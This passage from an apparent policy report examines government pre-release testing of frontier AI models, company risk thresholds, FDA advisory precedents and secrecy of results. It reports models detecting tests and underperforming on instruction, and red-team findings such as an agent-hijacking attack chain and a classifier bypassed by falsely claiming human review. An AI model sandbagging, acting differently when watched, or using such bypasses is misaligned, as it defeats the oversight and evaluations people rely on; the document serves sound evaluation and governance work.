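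Testing can also stop for practical reasons. AISI had its riskiest hacking tests on hold in September 2026, so a developer preparing a release at that time could not get results from those tests from the institute, even if it was willing to submit a model.

AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The security changes that ended the pause tightened its controls on that access. This makes the tests safer, but it may also make them less realistic and produce lower scores.

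### Models that suspect a test

Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, according to AISI's Trends Report. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns, based on the institute's pre-deployment testing, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

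A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behavior. AISI's Trends Report found that models could deliberately underperform when researchers told them to, but by late 2025 the institute had not seen a model do so unprompted during its tests.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most in tests of behaviour. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. But a behaviour test is supposed to show what a model would do in ordinary use, and if the model suspected a test in nearly every run, there would be few runs without suspicion to compare with the rest. Extra runs would mostly have the same defect. Developers often build similar scenarios for their own tests, so their results may not provide an independent check.

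A model might behave better than usual because it detects signs of a test, or it might treat an obviously artificial scenario as an exercise and do something it would avoid in real use. Misleadingly good behaviour is more dangerous because it gives a developer a reason to release the model.

### Why tests are more likely to miss an ability than invent one

A completed task is strong evidence that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or stopped too early. Weak elicitation, missing tests and graders weaker than the model all tend to lower the measured risk. AISI accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Leaked tasks are the main source of error in the other direction, and testers can limit this error by writing new questions.

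It is less clear whether tests underestimate the harm that follows from an ability. A simulated network without defenders makes an attack easier than it would be in reality. An answer obtained through a jailbreak may not be dangerous, since it may be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use.

In biology, the evidence on whether AI helps novices is mixed. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virology procedure, compared with people using only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.) But writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, and a 2025 trial by Active Site found that AI did not improve novices' performance in a real laboratory. Anyone who had inferred practical help from high scores on written tests would have overestimated the risk from the models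 of that time.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the trial participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, so the trial's result is now out of date. Developers who still relied on it could all make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk.

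### Private tasks, human baselines and longer access

Private tasks are the most direct remedy for leaks. AISI wrote its own chemistry and biology tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. NIST similarly plans to grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, using a new evaluation platform (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they never see. The questions may also pass through the developer's servers during a test, so the developer has to keep them out of later training.

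Human baselines make scores easier to interpret. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. By 2025 the best model was about 60% above the biology baseline, which implies a score of roughly 61%. Without the baseline, a developer might have read 61% as mediocre. But a baseline does not prove that the questions are sound, since experts may score poorly because the questions are hard or because the answer key is wrong.

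The two weeks of work on one model's hacking tools are AISI's best published evidence for longer access, but they covered only that model and one kind of task. Two weeks is also almost half of the 30-day maximum under Executive Order 14409, and the testers would still have to run the full tests.

Institutes are also agreeing on common methods. An international network of ten members, including the American and British institutes, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document, NAAIMES (2026), warns that testing agents raises additional problems, such as how reliable the agent is and how testers set up its tools and isolated environment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from early 2026, acknowledges that consistent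 practices are only beginning to emerge. Common methods make results easier to compare, but a flaw in them would affect every institute that adopted them, which is one argument for also using independent evaluators.

### Measuring how much a model helps its users

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet that it improves test results. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

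In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with a model or with an ordinary alternative such as the internet, then compare the groups' performance. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, such as more skilled people choosing to use AI, but not errors that affect the whole study, such as an unrealistic task or participants who don't resemble real attackers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues, in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, point out that these methods are well established but that researchers have paid too little attention to how they work with frontier AI.

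One difficulty is finding a group that works without AI when most people already use it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoided this by comparing two models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design suits a developer that wants to know how much a new model adds to those already available. But everyone worked on the same task, so a larger pilot would measure the speed-up on that task more precisely without showing how much the model helps with others.

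## The same findings judged by different risk thresholds

Even if a test had no errors, each developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Developers do this by setting risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability or expected harm at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers with different thresholds can agree on every finding and still make different release decisions.

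### One estimate and three decisions

Suppose developers A, B and C are considering the same release, and all three accept a common assessment that it carries a 2% chance of serious harm. A releases models only if this chance is below 0.5%, B if it is below 1%, and C if it is below 5%. A and B hold back, but C releases, and the public faces a risk four times A's limit.

The assessment has removed any disagreement caused by noisy estimates, but the outcome now depends on the most permissive threshold, so only a finding of 5% or more would have stopped the release. The assessment could even cause the release. If C had privately estimated the risk at 6%, it would go ahead after seeing the agreed figure of 2%.

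C's release may then change the other two decisions. Attackers who already have C's model gain little from a second one, so A might calculate that its own release would add only 0.3 percentage points to the risk. That is below A's threshold if A counts only the added risk. B could reason the same way, and all three would release even though none had changed its threshold or disputed a finding.

### Where the thresholds come from

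A developer that weighs benefits against expected damage would release a model if

h × s < V ÷ (k × D).

Here h is the chance that the model would lead to serious harm without safeguards, and s is the share of that risk that remains with safeguards working. V is the value of the release, and D is the damage from serious harm, in the same units. The margin of caution is k, so a developer with a k of 2 wants the value to be at least twice the expected damage.

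If h is 20% and the safeguards remove 90% of the risk, the left side is 2%, as in the example. Let D be 100. B values the release at 1 and has a k of 1, so its threshold is 1%. A also values the release at 1 but has a k of 2, so its threshold is 0.5%. C has a k of 1 but values the release at 5, so its threshold is 5%.

The example assumed that everyone agreed on the left side. Real developers may not, because a hacking score is only the starting point for estimating h. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses involved, the stages of the attack and its likely impact, and then to look for the stages where AI would make a significant difference. Two companies with the same score could easily choose different attackers and targets.

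Trust in safeguards can matter just as much. If A believed that its safeguards removed 99% of the risk instead of 90%, its estimate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and even A would release. A government test can measure how many hours experts need to break the safeguards, but someone still has to judge from that result what share of real attacks the safeguards would prevent.

The value a company assigns to a release may include revenue, help for people defending computer systems, or money for safety research. The company may also leave out some of the damage. If B counted only a fifth of it, because the rest would fall on other people, its threshold would rise from 1% to 5%. Anthropic promises in its policy to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but companies have no common scale for weighing the two.

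Developers who agreed about all of that could still choose different values of k, because they could disagree about how much extra caution a small chance of a very large loss deserves. That is a value judgment and cannot be settled by testing the model.

### Company rules on hacking ability

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Decoder reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and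 management makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigations. The risks it covers include cyber misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the document. An internal governance body must approve a written safety case before a broad release, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

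Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber trigger | None | High and Critical levels | Critical Capability Level |
| Required response | None specific to cyber | Adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Mitigations, recommended security levels and an approved safety case |
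| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance body |
| If rivals do less | Some commitments to delay no longer apply | The company may adjust its requirements, under conditions | The company acknowledges that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

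None of the three frameworks gives an acceptable probability of harm like the percentages in the example. Google DeepMind (2025) says it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable, but that leaves the company to choose the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. It points out that the threshold depends on automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can replace them. It also says the framework is unclear about how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards against misuse will work.

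A company can have trouble applying even its own threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced its whole policy later that month, then reworded the new policy's automated-research threshold in April and again in July.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually adds safeguards rather than cancelling the release. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber. OpenAI says earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were at High. When the company announced the new rating on 1 September 2026, it described the stronger safeguards it would release Astra with.

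The frameworks also let one company's threshold affect another's. OpenAI's clause on rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards still requires OpenAI to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This limits how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but it could still lower them a lot if the rival were very permissive.

Anthropic's commitments work the other way round, becoming stricter when rivals are strict. It will match or exceed its competitors' protections, and delay its own models until it can, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" refers to automated AI research, so a model that was only very good at hacking would not count. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, notes that earlier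 versions of the policy also allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The closest real case of similar findings and different releases comes from April 2026. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. Anthropic also began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale a few weeks later. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but had a very different launch.

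UK AISI's results partly support the sceptics. GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, completing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute also tested both models on six shorter hacking tasks, each of which it estimated would take an expert at least eight hours. With a tight limit on how much text the models could process, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

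But a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This difference could easily be luck, because two equally good models with nine successes between them in 20 attempts would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, which is better evidence that it had moved ahead of GPT-5.5.

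The comparison has other limitations too. Both models scored so close to the maximum on the longest tasks that the tests could have missed a real gap between them. The results do not compare the two companies' safeguards, which may have justified different release terms. The releases also came at different times, and OpenAI made its decision after Anthropic had publicly warned about models with this level of skill. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for a limited release. It is therefore impossible to tell which part of the formula led the two companies to different decisions, or whether they would have disagreed about the same model.

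The two companies' written thresholds do not explain the difference well. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and rated its models of that period High, a rating that allowed general release with adequate safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold but was more cautious, and its log of changes since February contains no entry about removing one. Five days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development even when its policy did not require it to.

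UK AISI's tests could not have shown whether Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of Critical, because that definition concerns well-protected systems and the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. The model succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but those tested skills separately. To decide whether the model met the threshold, a company would have had to guess for itself how the model would perform against defended targets.

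### Reasons to keep thresholds different

Nobody knows the right threshold. If every developer used the same wrong one, they would all release dangerous models because the limit was too high, or all withhold useful models from the people who defend hospitals and banks because it was too low. Different release terms also produce evidence. If one company restricts a model and another sells a similar one openly, the presence or absence of misuse afterward helps show whether each decision was right, although the public suffers any harm that results.

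Companies also have different products and customers. Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The same hacking score can therefore mean a small risk at one company and a large one at another.

This is a good argument against a common limit on capability, but a weaker one against a common limit on the risk that remains after safeguards, because companies can meet that limit in different ways. Suppose the limit is 1%. If a public product has a 20% chance of leading to serious harm without safeguards, its safeguards must remove 95% of the risk. If another company sells the same model only to vetted customers, and this lowers the chance to 2%, its safeguards need to remove only half of the risk.

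Differences in the models' usefulness are harder to dismiss. A model that helps repair thousands of security flaws may justify more risk than one that writes slightly better advertisements, much as patients accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill.

### What a shared threshold would require

The main reason for a shared threshold is that the people who would suffer the damage did not choose C's 5%, and many of them may not be C's customers. If all three developers had adopted B's threshold of 1%, none would have released the model. If they had settled on 5% to get C to agree, nothing would have changed. Adopting A's 0.5% would in effect give the most cautious developer a veto.

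A limit on each model's risk would not cap the total risk. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 3%.

Existing laws do not set a common risk threshold. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit these rules, and kept its own framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

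Someone would also have to check the estimates. Under a shared limit of 1%, C could decide its safeguards were better than it had thought and report a risk of 0.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Countries would harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Until then, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

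OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, stronger public institutions for testing models before release, and collective action among developers. Transparency rules would let outsiders see that C's threshold was 5%, but C could keep it at that level.

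## How often decision-makers follow advice that does not bind them

The voluntary agreements do not oblige AI developers to act on government findings, so the value of testing depends partly on how often developers do so anyway. There is little data on this, but drug regulation has a much longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has for decades asked panels of outside experts for advice that it is free to reject. Researchers have compared the panels' votes with the agency's decisions.

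### How an FDA committee works

The FDA's advisory committees took their current form under a 1972 law, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The agency does not have to consult them about a drug and usually doesn't. It consults them mainly about important new types of medicine and hard decisions, such as whether to approve a drug that many patients want but that may do little for them.

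Most members are medical and scientific experts from outside the agency. Others represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA adds temporary members to the standing ones for particular meetings. Temporary members made up half of the participants at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

At a meeting, the company and the FDA's scientists present their analyses in public, and outsiders can often comment. The committee then usually votes on a question from the agency, such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, whether to approve an existing drug for another disease, or whether to add a warning to a label. The votes are only recommendations, and FDA leaders make the final decision, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*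 explains.

### How often the FDA agrees with its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs, devices and other medical products. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was split. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

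*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of drug advisory committees between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's decision matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared, or 88%. When they differed, the FDA more often approved a drug its advisers had opposed than rejected one they had supported.

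Most of this apparent conflict arises because the researchers waited different lengths of time before counting. The table gives Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs.

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |
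| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

After one year, the FDA had followed yes votes and no votes about equally often. When it disagreed with its advisers, it was stricter than they were 73% of the time, close to the share that Zhang and colleagues found. The FDA later granted more approvals in both groups, which raised its agreement with the yes votes and lowered its agreement with the no votes.

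The 67% figure therefore overstates how often the FDA went against its committees' advice. Many of the late approvals came years after the vote, when the agency may have had evidence that the committee never saw. The FDA rarely asked a committee to vote again, doing so for only eight drugs. Six of those had received a no in the first vote. All eight received a yes in the second, and the FDA approved them all.

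Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote.

The best-known case of the FDA rejecting its advisers' view is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Ten of the 11 committee members voted against it, and several resigned when the agency approved it in June 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Aaron Kesselheim, one of those who resigned, later co-wrote the Daval study. The FDA used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early or indirect signs of benefit while it gathers more evidence.

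### Fewer meetings since 2025

The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, the head of its drug centre, said the agency wanted to get away from votes on individual drugs, which he considered redundant and a lot of work. Tidmarsh left that autumn, but no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the FDA held 14 meetings across all its committees in 2025, down from 38 the year before.

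The agency may also have become more willing to overrule the committees it does consult. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a narrower count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the FDA went against its advisers three times out of seven in 2025, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024. In two of the three cases, it approved a drug after a no vote. Seven is a very small sample, though. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

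The way members are chosen has changed too. In April 2025 the FDA limited the role of employees of companies it regulates, to increase public trust. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members, whereas career staff used to handle the process. In September 2026 the FDA began a nationwide search for scientific experts and consumer representatives (FDA 2026).

### Why agreement is not influence

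Daval and colleagues give three possible reasons why an agency and its advisory committee might agree, say, 88% of the time. The committee may persuade the agency, it may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may set up the committee to favour the decision it wants.

Some agreement would occur even if the votes and the decisions had nothing to do with each other, because both are usually favourable. The committees supported 69% of new drugs, and the FDA had approved 63% within a year. Unrelated judgements in those proportions would match

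0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37 ≈ 55%

of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so the two are clearly connected, but the connection could simply be that both sides looked at the same evidence. If the agency and the committee each reached the right answer 93% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would agree in 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87%, of cases without ever hearing from each other.

An agency's decision can match the advice it received without having been influenced by it. In July 2025 the FDA rejected deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. It agreed to look at a revised application, and in July 2026 an advisory committee voted 9–3 that the results did not show substantial evidence of effectiveness (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA rejected the therapy again in November,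 which pharmaphorum reported under the headline *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026). But the FDA had already rejected the therapy once before the committee met, and its scientists had expressed doubts about the data, so it might well have rejected it again without a vote.

Agreement is even less informative when the agency has chosen its advisers for their views. In June 2026 the FDA was preparing a meeting on peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel would include experts who promote these drugs (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four of them despite a lack of substantive evidence (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If the FDA takes that advice,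 the decision will count as agreement in the statistics.

### A comparison that would show influence

To measure the influence of advice, researchers need to know what the decision-maker would have done without it. The simplest approach is to record the decision-maker's provisional decision before giving the advice.

Two hypothetical agencies each write down provisional decisions on 100 drugs before hearing from a committee. At the first agency, the committee agrees with 85 of the decisions, and the agency changes 3 of the other 15. At the second, the committee agrees with 60, and the agency changes 28 of the other 40. Both agencies follow the committee 88% of the time, but the advice changes 3 decisions at the first and 28 at the second.

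An agency might also change its mind for reasons unrelated to the committee's advice, such as new trial data. To allow for this, it could take a group of drugs that are equally hard to judge, send a random half to committee review, and compare how often its decisions change in each half.

Withholding safety findings from an AI developer for the sake of an experiment would be hard to defend. An institute could instead ask the developer to record its planned release date, customers and safeguards before it sees any results. The institute could then compare that plan with the actual release and ask the developer which changes the findings had caused.

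### What AI developers changed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects.

In the first, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. It found two new flaws that it initially thought attackers could not exploit. When it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had early access to the product but apparently found the flaws after its release.

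In the second, UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing started again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to fix the product, some to enforce its usage rules better, and some to retrain the classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content.

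Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect its models from jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers got past one classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the weakness. After another attack, a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

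| Developer's response to a government finding | Cases in the two accounts |
|---|---|
| Strengthened safeguards during testing before a release | Some at both companies, but neither gives a number |
| Fixed a flaw after a release | Apparently both flaws in ChatGPT Agent; an unstated number at Anthropic |
| Delayed or refused a release | None mentioned |

OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT Agent are better evidence of influence than the FDA's agreement rate. OpenAI had not noticed the flaws until CAISI reported them, and it then fixed them immediately, so CAISI's report almost certainly caused the fixes. OpenAI might have found the flaws itself later, but users would have been exposed in the meantime.

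However, the developers could make these fixes and still sell the product. A repair that takes one working day costs a company far less than a month's delay, and a company can redesign safeguards while customers use the model. The two accounts therefore show that developers will act on findings when doing so doesn't stop a release, but they don't show what a company would do if the only adequate response was to wait.

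The export controls on Anthropic's models and the limited first release of GPT-5.6 should be counted separately, because the public record does not show that a test finding prompted either, and Anthropic had to comply with the controls.

### A record that the companies wrote

CAISI announced that its work had led to "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, as did the UK AI Security Institute. Even the UK institute's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's account.

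A company has much more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed quickly than a warning it ignored. OpenAI says what some of UK AISI's reports led to, but not how many led to no change, so outsiders cannot work out how often the company acted on the findings. Neither of the two accounts mentions a delay, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a company might keep quiet about a delay that could alarm investors or help a rival.

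Calculating an agreement rate like the FDA's would also require recommendations about release, which the AI institutes have not published. When the American institute signed its first agreements in 2024, it planned to give feedback on possible safety improvements, according to CAISI. An institute can point out a weakness in such feedback without advising the company to hold the model back.

### Judging someone else's product

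FDA committees advise a public body about another organisation's product, whereas AI institutes advise the company that made the product and will profit from it. The medical equivalent would be Capricor hearing the 9–3 vote and then deciding for itself whether to start selling deramiocel.

Drug approval also has a different default from AI release. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so doubt and delay keep it from patients. A planned AI launch may go ahead even when the developer's managers are unsure, because the developer can release its model unless it decides not to.

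For these reasons, the FDA's record probably overstates what voluntary AI testing can achieve. The 97% figure for yes votes is almost irrelevant, because a developer that wants to release a model will readily accept favorable advice. The no votes are a better comparison, and 88% of those drugs were still unapproved a year later. But the FDA had no revenue at stake, although it does face pressure from companies and patients. A developer that would lose sales and its lead over rivals has more reason to find fault with unwelcome advice.

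A developer may still heed a warning for fear of what the government would do if it didn't, or of being blamed for an attack that testers had predicted. Engineers who work with the testers every week may also take their findings more seriously than a distant agency would. Even so, developers are unlikely to be as detached as a regulator.

### Would publishing reasons help?

One possible remedy is to let developers keep the final decision but require them, whenever they go against a tester's advice, to publish that advice and their reasons for not following it. This requirement would go further than California's disclosure law.

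In September 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters in which it explains its rejections to companies. Tidmarsh argued that the letters made meetings on individual drugs redundant. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that a letter explains a decision after the agency has made it, whereas a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. The letters also cover only rejections, so they would not have explained the approval of aducanumab.

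Published reasons can still provide information that a decision alone does not. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA's November 2026 statement on deramiocel accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the rules that keep participants and researchers from knowing who receives the treatment. Outsiders can check how far these reasons overlap with the committee's discussion. That overlap is better evidence of influence than the fact that the FDA and the committee both said no, although an organisation's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

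A duty to explain would mainly make ignoring advice more embarrassing for an AI developer. That would make little difference when the advice calls for a one-day repair, which the company would make anyway, or a delay that might cost it billions. It could matter for advice between these extremes, for example when testers recommend two more weeks of work on a safeguard and the company would rather keep its launch date. Embarrassment is not always enough, since the FDA approved aducanumab even though the vote was public and the backlash predictable.

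The duty could also discourage developers from asking for advice. The FDA can still overrule its committees but consults them less, a trend that began well before aducanumab. AI developers can likewise decline a test, or ask for measurements without a recommendation. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover untested models too, requiring a company that releases one to explain why no outside body had examined it.

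Testers might soften advice they knew would become public, and some findings are too dangerous to publish. A developer could meet the duty with a short statement that leaves out the details of any attack, and the institute would check the statement for accuracy. Even if such statements rarely stopped a release, they would include the warnings that companies had chosen not to follow, which the accounts from 2025 omit.

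## Secrecy of test results and what other developers cannot learn

When a government institute finds a weakness in one company's model, that company can repair it, but a rival whose model has the same weakness may never hear about it. Whether a test can serve as a common assessment therefore depends on who sees the results.

### Who sees a result

| Who | What they see of a test before release |
|---|---|
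| The testing institute | All of its own results and test tasks |
| The tested developer | The findings about its own model |
| Other government agencies | Tests they take part in, and whatever the institute passes on |
| Rival developers | What the institute or the tested developer publishes |
| The public | The same as rival developers |

In the United States, the "other agencies" include the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among those the institute works with. The American and British institutes also have a memorandum on sharing research and model tests, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Executive Order 14409 allows but does not require agencies to show assessments to other developers.

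By May 2026, five American companies had testing agreements with CAISI. If each company sees only its own results, it cannot tell how its model compares with the others or learn from weaknesses found in them. Yet a flaw in CAISI's methods still affects all five companies.

The institute can use some of what it learns from testing one developer's model to help another developer without revealing the first one's results. After breaking developer A's safeguards, its staff can try the same attack on developer B's next model. If the attack works, B learns about the weakness in its own model. This requires B to submit a model, and by then customers may have been using B's current one for months.

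Companies also publish some findings in the technical documents that accompany a release. Transformer points out that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or its findings stayed private.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, adds that the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological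 weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but her statement did not explain the pause.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's news pages show only five public reports on developers' models. Two were the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could already use: several from DeepSeek in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. So most of the institute's results were already private before anyone ordered a halt, and it had apparently published no full report on an American model since December 2024.

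Even the existence of the testing had become sensitive. The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the May agreements from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

### The objections

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and wanted the two bodies to work together. He favored openness largely because of competition with China. Published findings, he argued, help American researchers and companies build better tests, and businesses had learned about security flaws in DeepSeek's models from CAISI's reports.

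In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to explain why CAISI had been blocked from publishing. He also complained that its latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study both. NIST's 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, criticised censorship, but the key findings of the summer 2026 assessments do not mention it.

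Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises another objection, that decisions made in secret are hard to contest. Readers of the 2024 reports could not have worked out that some of the rankings rested on a single task if the institutes had not published their figures.

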